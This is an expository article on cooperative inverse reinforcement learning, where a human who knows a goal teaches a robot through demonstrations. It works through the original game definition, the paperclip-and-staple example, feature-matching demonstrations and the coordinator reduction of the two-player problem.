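# Instructive behaviour as optimal play in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

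## The game: one player knows the goal, the other must learn it

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working on the same task. It is a game with two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" can stand for any AI system. Both players earn the same reward, which depends on a goal that only the human knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model, which many later papers call an assistance game. Much of the interest in it comes from the finding that a human who plays well often passes over the most efficient action, because the robot can learn more about what she wants from a less efficient one.

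### Learning a goal by watching

The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns numbers to states and actions, and an algorithm searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects a high total reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the inverse problem as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, took the behaviour to be optimal and characterised the set of reward functions that would make it so. That set is usually large, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. An algorithm therefore needs a further assumption to choose one reward function.

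In the early to mid 2010s, some researchers expected to use this technique to give AI systems human values. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher who worked on a variant of CIRL as an intern in 2017 recalls that the naive version of the plan was to collect a huge record of human behaviour, infer the reward function behind it, and train an AI to maximise that function. People knew at the time that the plan had problems, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated two of them with examples about coffee.

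People's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee. A robot that inferred their reward function and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself, which wouldn't help anyone. An easy solution is to make the robot's objective to maximise the human's reward, and let the robot learn what that reward is.

The other, deeper problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach it. Someone making a quick cup has no reason to show where the backup supplies are, demonstrate what to do when the pot has sat too long on the hot plate, or explain her steps. The robot only watches, so it cannot ask what the button with the steam symbol does or brew a bad first cup under guidance. The framework doesn't allow for any of these, though they would all help the robot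 learn.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use "demonstration by expert" for the assumption that the human acts to do the task well and ignores what the robot learns from watching. A human who satisfies this assumption is a *literal human*. A *teaching human*, whom many papers call "pedagogic", also considers how her action changes the robot's later help.

### The definition

Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where

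- S is the set of states of the world, which both players can see;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the players take actions aᴴ and aᴿ in state s;
- Θ is the set of possible goal parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one and stays fixed during play;
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward that both players receive;
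- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and goal parameters;
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) illustrate the symbols with a cooking game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or a tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), and she cannot tell the robot which. The state is a count of the ingredients prepared so far. At each step, each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both receive a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. Θ has two members here, but the definition allows it to have more, and they can be more complex. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero*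 that for a coding task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

Play begins with a draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Both players know P₀ and see the starting state, but only the human sees θ. At each step they look at the current state, choose their actions and earn a shared reward. Each then sees what the other did, and T determines the next state. In the 2016 definition, the robot's policy takes past states and actions as input but not past rewards, so the robot cannot infer θ from its rewards and has to learn it from what the human does.

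The definition also assumes that the human knows θ perfectly. The *Post-mortem* says its author found this odd even as an intern, since people often cannot say whether they like durian or cilantro until they have tried it. In the 2017 variant, the human had only her own experience to learn from. Most of the literature on teaching, though, starts with a human who knows her goal.

### Hidden goals and beliefs

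If the robot could also see θ, the game would reduce to a Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single decision-maker always sees the state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The two players could then act as one controller that picks the pair (aᴴ, aᴿ). The reward they would get this way is the *oracle value*, and no strategies in the real game can beat it on average.

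In the real game, θ is hidden from the robot. The standard tool for hidden information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision-maker cannot see the full state but receives observations that give clues about it. The cooking game becomes a POMDP if the human chooses ingredients by looking only at her recipe and what is already on the counter. She is then part of the robot's environment, her recipe is the hidden part of the state, and her actions are the observations.

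The robot keeps track of what it has learned in a *belief* b, a probability distribution over goal parameters. After each human action it applies Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ) · b(θ)

Each goal's new probability is its old one times the chance that a human with that goal would have acted as she did, rescaled so that the total is 1. For example, the literal human whom Malik and colleagues use as their baseline starts by picking any of the three ingredients with equal chance if she wants soup, and meat or bread with equal chance if she wants a sandwich. If the robot initially considers the two meals equally likely and she picks tomatoes, it becomes certain that she wants soup. Bread has probability 1/2 under "sandwich" and 1/3 under "soup", so picking it raises the robot's belief in a sandwich only from 50% to 60%.

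In the optimal solution that Malik and colleagues computed, she instead chooses tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, so the robot can infer her goal from either action. Doing nothing prepares no food, and the literal policy gives it probability zero for both meals, so a robot that expected a literal human could conclude nothing from it. What the robot can learn from an action therefore depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done with other goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) singles this out as a distinctive feature of assistance games. For the same reason, the POMDP above no longer applies once she starts to plan around the robot's belief, since the rule for interpreting her actions is no longer a fixed part of the environment.

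Zero probabilities cause trouble for another reason: real people make mistakes, and under a model of perfect play a single slip would rule out the true goal for good. Most work therefore uses the *Boltzmann-rational* human, who chooses each action with probability

πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, aᴴ; θ))

where Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action now and play continues from there. The coefficient β says how reliably she picks the better action. With two actions worth 1 and 0, she takes the better one about 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. Near β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she never errs.

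The formula does not specify what Q measures. If Q measures how well the human would do working alone, the formula describes a noisy literal human. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) instead defines Q as the team's expected reward, which accounts for how her action changes the robot's belief, so the formula describes a noisy teacher.

### What counts as a solution

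A pair of policies (πᴴ, πᴿ) has an expected return

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

with the average taken over the prior and over everything random in play. A *best response* is a policy that makes J as large as possible while the other player's policy stays fixed. If each policy is a best response to the other, the pair is an *equilibrium*. The *optimal policy pair* has the highest J of all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best the players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ.

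*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) notes that every optimal pair is an equilibrium. A game may have several optimal pairs, but an equilibrium need not be optimal. Suppose a human can press either of two buttons without penalty, and a robot must guess which of two equally likely goals she has, for a reward of 1 if it is right. If she presses at random and the robot ignores the buttons, neither can gain by changing policy alone, and they earn 1/2 on average. They would earn 1 if she used a different button for each goal and the robot knew which was which. So a proof that two policies are best responses to each other does not show that they perform well.

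Policies may depend on the whole history of play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) prove that some optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's belief, plus θ for the human. Laidlaw and colleagues cite this result when they let the human's policy depend only on the state and θ, but the result keeps the robot's belief as an input. A human whose policy ignores that belief cannot stop explaining once the robot has understood.

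### Teaching that nobody asked for

The central remark of the 2016 paper is short. Because one reward function pays both players, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although neither aim appears anywhere in the definition. To see where the reason comes from, split the value of a human action into two parts:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ · (expected value of continuing from state s′ with belief b′)

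Her action affects the first part directly. It affects the second through the next state s′ and the robot's next belief b′, since a robot with a better belief will do more useful things later. An action that earns less reward now is therefore better if it improves b′ enough. A literal human ignores this effect on b′, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games the team earns less reward as a result.

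Researchers had studied teaching as an optimisation problem long before CIRL. In *optimal teaching*, a teacher looks for the examples that train a learner most efficiently. Cakmak and Lopes applied the idea to reward functions in 2012. Their teacher picks the starting states for an expert's demonstrations to minimise the uncertainty of a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning. The learner's knowledge is the objective there, whereas in a CIRL game it matters only because it allows the learner to help, a difference that Fisac and colleagues call critical. If the cook's next two steps are the same for soup and sandwich, she has no reason to give up a useful move now to reveal her recipe, as long as she can still reveal it in time. A teacher who cared only about the robot's uncertainty would reveal it immediately.

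A closer relative is the hidden-goal MDP of Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. An assistant watches a person whose goal it cannot see, such as finding a particular folder on her computer, and takes actions to save her effort. The two alternate turns and share the reward, much as in CIRL. But the person's policy π is given as part of the problem definition. It depends only on the current state and her goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". The assistant treats her behaviour as a fixed part of its environment. This lets the model accommodate clumsy or habitual users without explaining their behaviour, but it cannot predict that she will change her behaviour when the assistant becomes better at inferring her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player in CIRL for this reason. Laidlaw and colleagues treat the two models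 as one idea under two names, which is fair for the assistant's task but hides this difference.

### Who moves first

Papers on CIRL differ on the order of play within a step, and this order affects which actions can work as signals. In the original definition, and in Laidlaw and colleagues' version, both players choose their actions simultaneously, so what the robot learns from the human's action can influence its behaviour only from the next step on.

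Fisac and colleagues have the robot go first, reasoning that people can usually tell what a robot is about to do from the start of its movement. Malik and colleagues also let the human's choice depend on the robot's current action, so her move can be a response to it. In Fisac and colleagues' cooking game, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On the second turn she waits. A teaching human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so a robot that expects to be taught can conclude that she wants soup. If she had to choose without knowing the robot's move, her waiting could also mean that she expected the robot to add the spinach.

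Two papers from 2026 use the reverse order, in which the human acts first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the robot observe the human's action, update its belief and respond within the same step. Teaching can therefore help even in a one-step game, whereas under the other two orders the robot's only action would come too early to benefit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) depends on this order even more, because its game is repeated and the human's goal can change every round. Her policy maps goals to actions, and the assistant's maps her actions to responses. If both moved at once, her goal might have changed by the time the assistant could respond to her action.

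None of these orders needs a new theory. Emmons and colleagues note that their general model covers all three, and the 2016 paper builds a turn-based game out of the simultaneous one by ignoring whichever player is off turn. But the formulas differ between orders. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's notation, the robot acts on b⁺, its belief *after* seeing the human's current action. In Fisac and colleagues' notation, it acts on the belief it held before. An action that is wasted under one order may be the best available signal under another, so it helps to check which belief the robot acts on before comparing two published solutions.

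## Working out the human's best move: when teaching beats doing the task well

A human who teaches gives up some reward now so that the robot can earn more later, and she has to compare the two amounts to find her best move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this comparison for a game small enough to solve by hand. A human and a robot make office supplies, and only the human knows how much she values paperclips relative to staples. She goes first and makes two items: two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees what she made, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where the goal parameter θ lies between 0 and 1. At the start, the robot considers every value of θ equally likely.

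The robot can make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. The mixed batch is always worth 50, because a paperclip and a staple together are worth 1. Ninety staples are worth more than that if θ is below 4/9, and ninety paperclips are worth more if θ is above 5/9. So a robot that knew θ would make the mixed batch only if the human valued paperclips and staples almost equally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an apprenticeship game. It has a learning phase, in which the robot can watch the human act, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. Here each phase lasts one action, and the rewards from both count.

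### Solving the game

A literal human considers only the two items she makes herself. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 her three options are worth the same, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each.

The robot's best response to her follows from Bayes' rule. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Making 90 staples is then worth 67.5 on average, while making 50 of each is worth 50, so it makes the staples. By symmetry, if it sees two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, since 90 of one kind would be worth only 45.

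Now keep the robot's policy fixed and let the human choose again. She knows how the robot will respond to each action, so she is really choosing between three totals:

| She makes | The robot then makes | Together | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

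The top two rows are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The bottom two are equal when 92θ = 51, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best move is therefore to make two staples when θ is below 41/92, two paperclips when it is above 51/92, and one of each in between. The literal human makes one of each only when θ = 0.5.

When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. This leads the robot to make a mixed batch worth 50 instead of ninety staples worth 45.9, a gain of 4.1. The team ends up with 51 instead of 46.92.

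The robot has no reason to change its policy in reply. When it sees one paperclip and one staple, it now believes that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, but the mean is still 0.5 and a mixed batch is still best. When it sees two staples, the mean falls from 0.25 to about 0.22, which makes staples an even better choice. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this as the game's optimal equilibrium, though the players could also settle on a reversed convention in which the human makes two staples to ask for paperclips.

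### How much teaching earns

The average over all values of θ shows what teaching is worth before anyone knows the human's preferences. With a literal human, the team makes 92 of whichever item she prefers. The preferred item is worth 3/4 on average, so the expected total is 92 × 3/4 = 69.00. With a teaching human it is

2 ∫₀^(41/92) 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 × (10/92) ≈ 63.73 + 5.54 = 69.27

where the integral covers the values of θ for which she makes two staples, the factor of 2 adds the matching values for paperclips, and the last term covers the middle band. The oracle value is the total if the robot already knew θ. The human would then make two of her preferred item, worth 1.50 on average, and the robot's batch would be worth 67.78, for a total of 69.28.

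Teaching therefore adds about 0.27, or 0.4%, close to the maximum of 0.28 that perfect knowledge would add. The whole gain comes from the 11% of cases in which θ falls in the middle band, where it averages 2.5 and approaches 5 as θ gets close to 0.5. Outside the band, the literal and the teaching human do the same thing.

The remaining gap of 0.006 between the teaching human and the oracle is almost entirely the reward she gives up on her own two items to signal to the robot. This loss also makes the band slightly narrower than the range from 4/9 to 5/9 in which a mixed batch is the robot's best choice. At θ = 0.445, for example, the robot's mixed batch would be worth 0.05 more than ninety staples, but she would give up 0.11 by asking for it.

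Whether teaching helps depends on what the robot can do with the information. If the robot could make only ninety staples or ninety paperclips, it could already work out which to make from a literal human's behaviour, and teaching would add nothing. Teaching helps in the original game because the literal human behaves the same way at θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.49, although she would want different help from the robot.

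She can also teach too much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate how the robot updates its belief with a human who makes two staples if θ is in the lowest third of its range, one of each item in the middle third and two paperclips in the top third. Her choice conveys 1.58 bits of information about θ, the most possible with three actions, compared with 1.39 for the best decision rule and 1 for the literal human's. But the team would earn only 68.11 on average, less than it earns with a literal human. At θ = 0.35, for example, she makes one of each and the team earns 51, when two staples would have led to 59.8.

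### What the robot does with its belief, and why expert demonstrations fail

Two theorems in the 2016 paper generalise parts of this calculation. By Theorem 2, the robot's best policy in the deployment phase of an apprenticeship game is the one that would be optimal if θ equalled the mean of its belief. For instance, after seeing a literal human make two staples, the robot should act as though θ were 0.25.

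This holds because the robot will learn nothing more, so its belief b stays fixed while it acts. It can only maximise its expected reward under that belief, and if the reward is linear in θ, averaging over θ gives the same result as using the average θ:

Σ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) = R(s, a; θ̄)

where θ̄ is the mean. Both conditions are necessary. A robot that could still learn might do better to try something informative first. And suppose that θ were the position of the one spot in a room that the human wanted cleaned. If the robot thought that two opposite corners were equally likely, the mean would be the middle of the room, where cleaning would earn nothing. With a reward like this, the robot has to average the reward functions themselves, and the result Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build on, by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, is about the mean reward.

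The theorem also makes the human's job easier, because she only has to move the robot's mean estimate of θ into the range where it does what she wants, rather than convey θ exactly. At θ = 0.49 she makes one of each. A robot that takes her to be literal wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, but it still makes the right batch.

Theorem 3 concerns the human. Write πᴱ for the policy of giving expert demonstrations, which is what a literal human does, and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. The theorem says that there are apprenticeship games in which

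br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ

The inner term is the robot's best response to a literal human, which is to infer θ by inverse reinforcement learning and then act on the mean. The outer term is the human's best response to that robot. The office game is enough to prove the theorem, because at θ = 0.49 the human's best response is to make one of each, and the literal policy does not do this. Hadfield-Menell (2021) writes out the proof, with the table of totals above, in the doctoral thesis *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*.

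Inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a literal human, but in some games the human can do better against it by departing from the literal policy. In those games the pair is not an equilibrium, so it can't be optimal, because every optimal pair is an equilibrium. The theorem proves only that such games exist. In the version where the robot must specialise, the literal policy remains a best response.

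Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, even if the system assumes expert demonstrations. A proof about optimal play can't establish this prediction about people. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) asked untrained people to choose informative demonstrations, and only 5 of 40 chose an optimal set.

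### Choosing a longer demonstration

In the office game the human has only three actions, so checking them all is easy. A demonstration on a map is a whole trajectory, and with four directions and 20 steps there are about a trillion sequences of moves. For each one, the human would have to work out what the robot would infer and how it would then behave. When rewards are linear in known features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace this search with an approximation.

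Suppose that the reward for being in state s is φ(s)ᵀθ, where φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, such as how close it is to each of several landmarks, and θ gives a weight to each number. The feature counts of a trajectory τ, written φ(τ), are the sum of these lists over the states in the trajectory. The total reward is then φ(τ)ᵀθ, which depends on the trajectory only through its feature counts.

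Linearity also tells the robot what to aim for. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard argument. If a robot's policy has the same expected feature counts as the demonstrator's behaviour, it earns the same reward under the true weights, even if the robot doesn't know what they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this with Theorem 2 and conclude that a robot which expects expert demonstrations should match the feature counts it observed. A human who knows this can choose her demonstration for the counts it contains:

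τᴴ = argmax over τ of [ φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ]

The first term is the reward she earns during the demonstration. The second penalises the squared distance between the feature counts she shows the robot and φ_θ, the counts it would expect, on average, from someone whose true weights are θ. η sets how much she cares about being informative, and at η = 0 she gives an expert demonstration.

The two terms conflict because φ_θ is an average over many possible trajectories, and she can show only one. Suppose she has ten steps to divide between spot A, worth 1 per step, and spot B, worth 0.8, with no travel time. An expert spends all ten at A and earns 10. But the robot allows for some noise, and expects a person with these preferences to average six steps at A and four at B. Her best demonstration spends three steps at B and earns 9.4 when η = 0.05, but spends all ten at A when η = 0.01.

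What she would ideally minimise is the robot's *regret*: the reward it would collect if it knew θ, minus the reward it does collect using its estimate. To compute the regret of a candidate demonstration, she would have to run the robot's inference and then solve its planning problem. Feature distance is much cheaper, and it is a reasonable substitute because of an inequality that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) derives for apprenticeship learning. If μ(π) and μ(π*) are the expected feature counts of the robot's policy and of the expert's, the difference in value between the two policies is at most

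‖θ‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(π*)‖

A small distance guarantees a small regret, but the regret can also be small when the distance is large. A robot may differ greatly from the expert on a feature with weight zero and lose no reward, so a human who follows the rule may spend effort correcting a difference that doesn't matter to her.

Matching also doesn't resolve the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. As the *Primer* notes, many estimates of θ fit the same feature counts, and they may lead the robot to act differently when it starts somewhere else.

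### Testing the rule with simulated humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a navigation task. For the first half of the time steps, the human steers a robot around a grid from the middle while the robot's learning algorithm observes. The robot then starts again from a random position and must collect reward by itself. The reward features measure closeness to 3 or 10 points whose positions both players know, and their weights come from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. The robot learns by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes better trajectories are exponentially more likely.

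Two programs, rather than people, played the human in this experiment. One gave the demonstration with the highest reward, and the other followed the feature-matching rule, with η tuned beforehand by cross-validation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both on the same 500 randomly drawn reward functions for each number of features.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which the map has two areas of high reward. The expert demonstration goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is and little else. The teaching demonstration visits both, so the robot infers a reward function much closer to the true one. This helps a robot that may start its own turn next to the lesser area.

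The teaching program did better on every measure. The thesis gives the average scores, for which lower is better:

| Measure | 3 features: expert | 3 features: teaching | 10 features: expert | 10 features: teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Difference in predicted behaviour (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

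The F statistic, which compares the effect of the demonstration policy with the leftover variation, was above 962 for all three measures (p < .0001). Teaching removed about 98% of the regret with 3 features and about 73% with 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that teaching is easier with fewer features. With 10, teaching brought the inferred rewards hardly any closer to the true ones but still removed most of the regret, so the robot can act well on an estimate that is still far off, as in the office game.

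These results are strong evidence about the algorithm but no evidence about people, because the teaching program has an exact model of how the robot learns, never makes a mistake, and can calculate feature counts that no person at a joystick could. The three measures also leave out the reward that the human gave up during her demonstration, since they assess only what the robot inferred or how it would act on it. That loss was tiny in the office game, but it might not be here, where the demonstration takes up half of the time steps. The scores alone therefore don't show how much the team gained overall.

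### A robot that expects some mistakes is easier to teach

The maximum-entropy learner has a parameter, called λ in the 2016 paper, that sets how close to optimal the human is assumed to be. It plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann-rational model. In a follow-up experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied λ and found that the regret remaining when the human used the teaching rule was lowest at intermediate values.

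At β = 0 the robot assumes that the human's behaviour has nothing to do with her preferences, so no demonstration can teach it anything. If β is very large, the robot expects the single best trajectory, and because many values of θ share the same best trajectory, she cannot show the robot which of them is hers. At intermediate values of β, the robot expects people with different preferences to behave at least slightly differently, so her demonstration can distinguish between more values of θ.

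The same problem occurs in the office game when β is low. Suppose the robot expects a Boltzmann-rational human who considers only the value of her own two items. If β is below about 0.34, the robot's mean estimate θ̄ stays above 4/9 even after it sees her make two staples, so it makes a mixed batch whatever she does. If β is higher, the robot responds to each action as in the table of totals, so her best decision rule has the same thresholds as before.

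The hand calculation has a weak point that disappears if the robot expects a little noise in the human's choices. The perfectly literal human makes one of each only at θ = 0.5, which has probability zero, and even then only because of how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues break the tie. If they had broken it differently, the robot would have had no basis for interpreting the action. A noisy human makes one of each most often when her preferences are balanced, so a robot that expects noise can interpret the action without a special rule.

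This finding concerns the noise that the robot expects in the human's behaviour. The teaching human in the experiment follows her rule exactly, so the finding doesn't mean that she would teach better by making mistakes.

### Earlier work on teaching and on readable motion

The optimal-teaching algorithm of Cakmak and Lopes, which picks the starting states for an expert's demonstrations, avoids the sacrifice. Each action the learner observes rules out every set of weights under which another action would have been better. The algorithm estimates the fraction of possible weights that remains and repeatedly adds the demonstration that shrinks it most. They show that choosing demonstrations one at a time in this way is guaranteed to come within a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best set of demonstrations.

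On maps with two possible routes, the algorithm starts its demonstrations where the routes are almost equally good. If one kind of terrain carries a higher penalty, the best starting point shifts to where the extra penalty just balances the extra distance of the longer route. A choice between nearly equal options reveals the most about the weights, much as the interesting values of θ in the office game lie close to 0.5. With random starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many on the other two.

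In all of these demonstrations, the teacher picks an informative starting point and then acts optimally from it, so she gives up no reward. The human in a CIRL game has to act in whatever situation she is in. If that situation isn't informative, she can teach only by taking an action other than the best one.

Later work made this kind of teaching more efficient and found a limit to it. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defined the problem as finding the set of demonstrations that takes the least effort to provide and brings the learner close enough to the target. It also introduced a learner that learns more from demonstrations by accounting for the fact that a teacher selected them. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can still leave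 the reward ambiguous. This happens when choices between some combinations of features come up only in another environment. The teacher then has to use a different environment.

Their algorithm therefore chooses the environments first and then the feedback. On small grid worlds, the learner had zero regret on layouts it had never seen, while spreading feedback randomly across the environments with the same budget left substantially more regret. The 2016 navigation experiment could not have revealed this problem because its robot learned and acted on the same map.

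In earlier work on robot motion, the roles are reversed, and the robot gives up some efficiency so that a person can infer its goal. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) considers a robot arm that reaches for one of two objects while a person tries to guess which. The observer is modelled as expecting efficient movement and judging each possible goal by how efficient the path so far would be for reaching it. The algorithm starts from the most efficient path and bends it so that the true goal seems more probable to the observer early on. If the target object is on the right, the arm swings out further to the right than it needs to.

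With two goals, a wider swing in the robot's path always raises the model's score, so Dragan and Srinivasa capped the path's inefficiency and tested several caps by showing people videos of a simulated robot. In the main study, with 297 usable responses, moderate exaggeration helped viewers identify the goal sooner, but raising the cap beyond a certain point brought no further benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers of the most exaggerated path were less confident about the goal than viewers of the moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

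The simulated learner in the navigation experiment could never react like that. All its hypotheses assume that the human is pursuing some weights θ with more or less skill, so no matter how strange a demonstration is, it cannot infer that she is doing something else.

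## Turning two players into one planning problem, and the cost of solving it exactly

To solve the office game, it was enough to fix one player's policy, find the other's best response, and swap roles until neither policy changed. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, call this the person-by-person approach. It stops when neither player can improve alone, so it finds an equilibrium, which may not be the optimal policy pair. A planner has to search over both policies at once to be sure of finding the optimal pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 that a single imagined decision-maker can do this search. This saves a great deal of work, but the remaining problem is still too large to solve exactly except in small games.

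### Why different information makes planning hard

The general model for a team like this is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents share one reward, and each gets its own, possibly partial, observations of the state. Each agent's policy maps its own history of observations to an action. A CIRL game is a Dec-POMDP with two agents, in which both see the world state but only the human sees θ.

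Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size), and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. Planning for one agent over a finite horizon is easier. It is P-complete for an MDP, so polynomial time is enough, and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, where exact algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

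The proof uses the puzzle of covering a square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles fit together. In the corresponding game, each of two agents sees one randomly chosen position on the grid and names a tile for it, without knowing which position the other sees. They incur a penalty if they name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring positions. A single agent that saw both positions could just choose two tiles that fit, but two agents who each see one position must have agreed beforehand on a tile for every position, so a pair of policies that never incurs the penalty is a full solution to the puzzle. The grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the game, since 20 binary digits can identify any one of a million rows.

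Since a CIRL game can be described as a Dec-POMDP, solving it is no harder than solving Dec-POMDPs in general, and may be easier. In a CIRL game only the human has private information, and she learns all of it at the start, whereas in the tiling game each agent knows something the other can't see. If the robot also had private observations, for example from a camera that only it could access, finding an optimal pair of policies would be NEXP-hard in general, as Emmons and colleagues note.

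### The coordinator

Nayyar and colleagues developed a method for teams whose members have some information in common. They illustrate it with two controllers that each see one shared bit and one private bit, and each output a bit. Each controller has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only the shared bit and tells each controller how to turn its private bit into an output. For each value of the shared bit there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of instructions, so the coordinator compares only 32 in total.

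In a CIRL game, the players share everything except θ, so an imagined coordinator sees the world state and all past actions. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The coordinator looks at the world state s and its belief b about θ.
2. It gives the human a *decision rule* δ, a table that lists an action for every possible goal parameter. It gives the robot a single action aᴿ, because the robot has no private information for a table to depend on.
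3. The human looks up her own θ in the table and takes the action δ(θ).
4. The coordinator sees her action aᴴ, rules out every goal for which the table lists a different action, and rescales the rest of its belief to add up to 1.
5. The world moves to its next state, and the coordinator issues new instructions.

In the cooking game of Malik and colleagues, for example, the optimal solution starts with a table that lists the human's action for each meal she might want: preparing tomatoes for soup and doing nothing for a sandwich. Meanwhile, the robot prepares meat. If the table listed bread for both meals, her action would reveal nothing about which one she wanted, and the robot's belief would stay at 50% for each.

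The coordinator takes this into account when it compares instructions. The value of a state and belief is

V(s, b) = max over (δ, aᴿ) of Σ b(θ) · [ R(s, δ(θ), aᴿ; θ) + γ · E V(s′, b′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible goals, E averages over the next state s′, and b′ is the belief after the coordinator sees δ(θ). The coordinator faces the same trade-off as the teaching human in the office game, but makes it for all her possible goals together.

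Nobody has to play the coordinator in practice, because its instructions depend only on information that both players have, so each player can work them out independently. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every set of policies for the team corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected total, and vice versa. The coordinator's best strategy therefore gives an optimal policy pair.

This assumes that the human and the robot do the same calculation and break ties the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players like this. They distinguish computing an optimal pair of policies from solving the game with a real person, but suggest that the optimal pair might still help train people to be better teachers.

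### Why the state and the belief are enough

The coordinator is one decision-maker with a partly hidden state, so it faces an ordinary POMDP. That state is the pair (s, θ), which can take |S| · |Θ| values, or 10,000 if there are 1,000 world states and 10 goals.

In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state also has to include everything each agent has privately observed, because the agents' next actions depend on it. If two agents each receive one of two private observations at every step, each has 1,024 possible histories after ten steps, for a total of more than a million combinations. In a CIRL game, the private information is a single draw of θ, so it never grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reduction as exponential.

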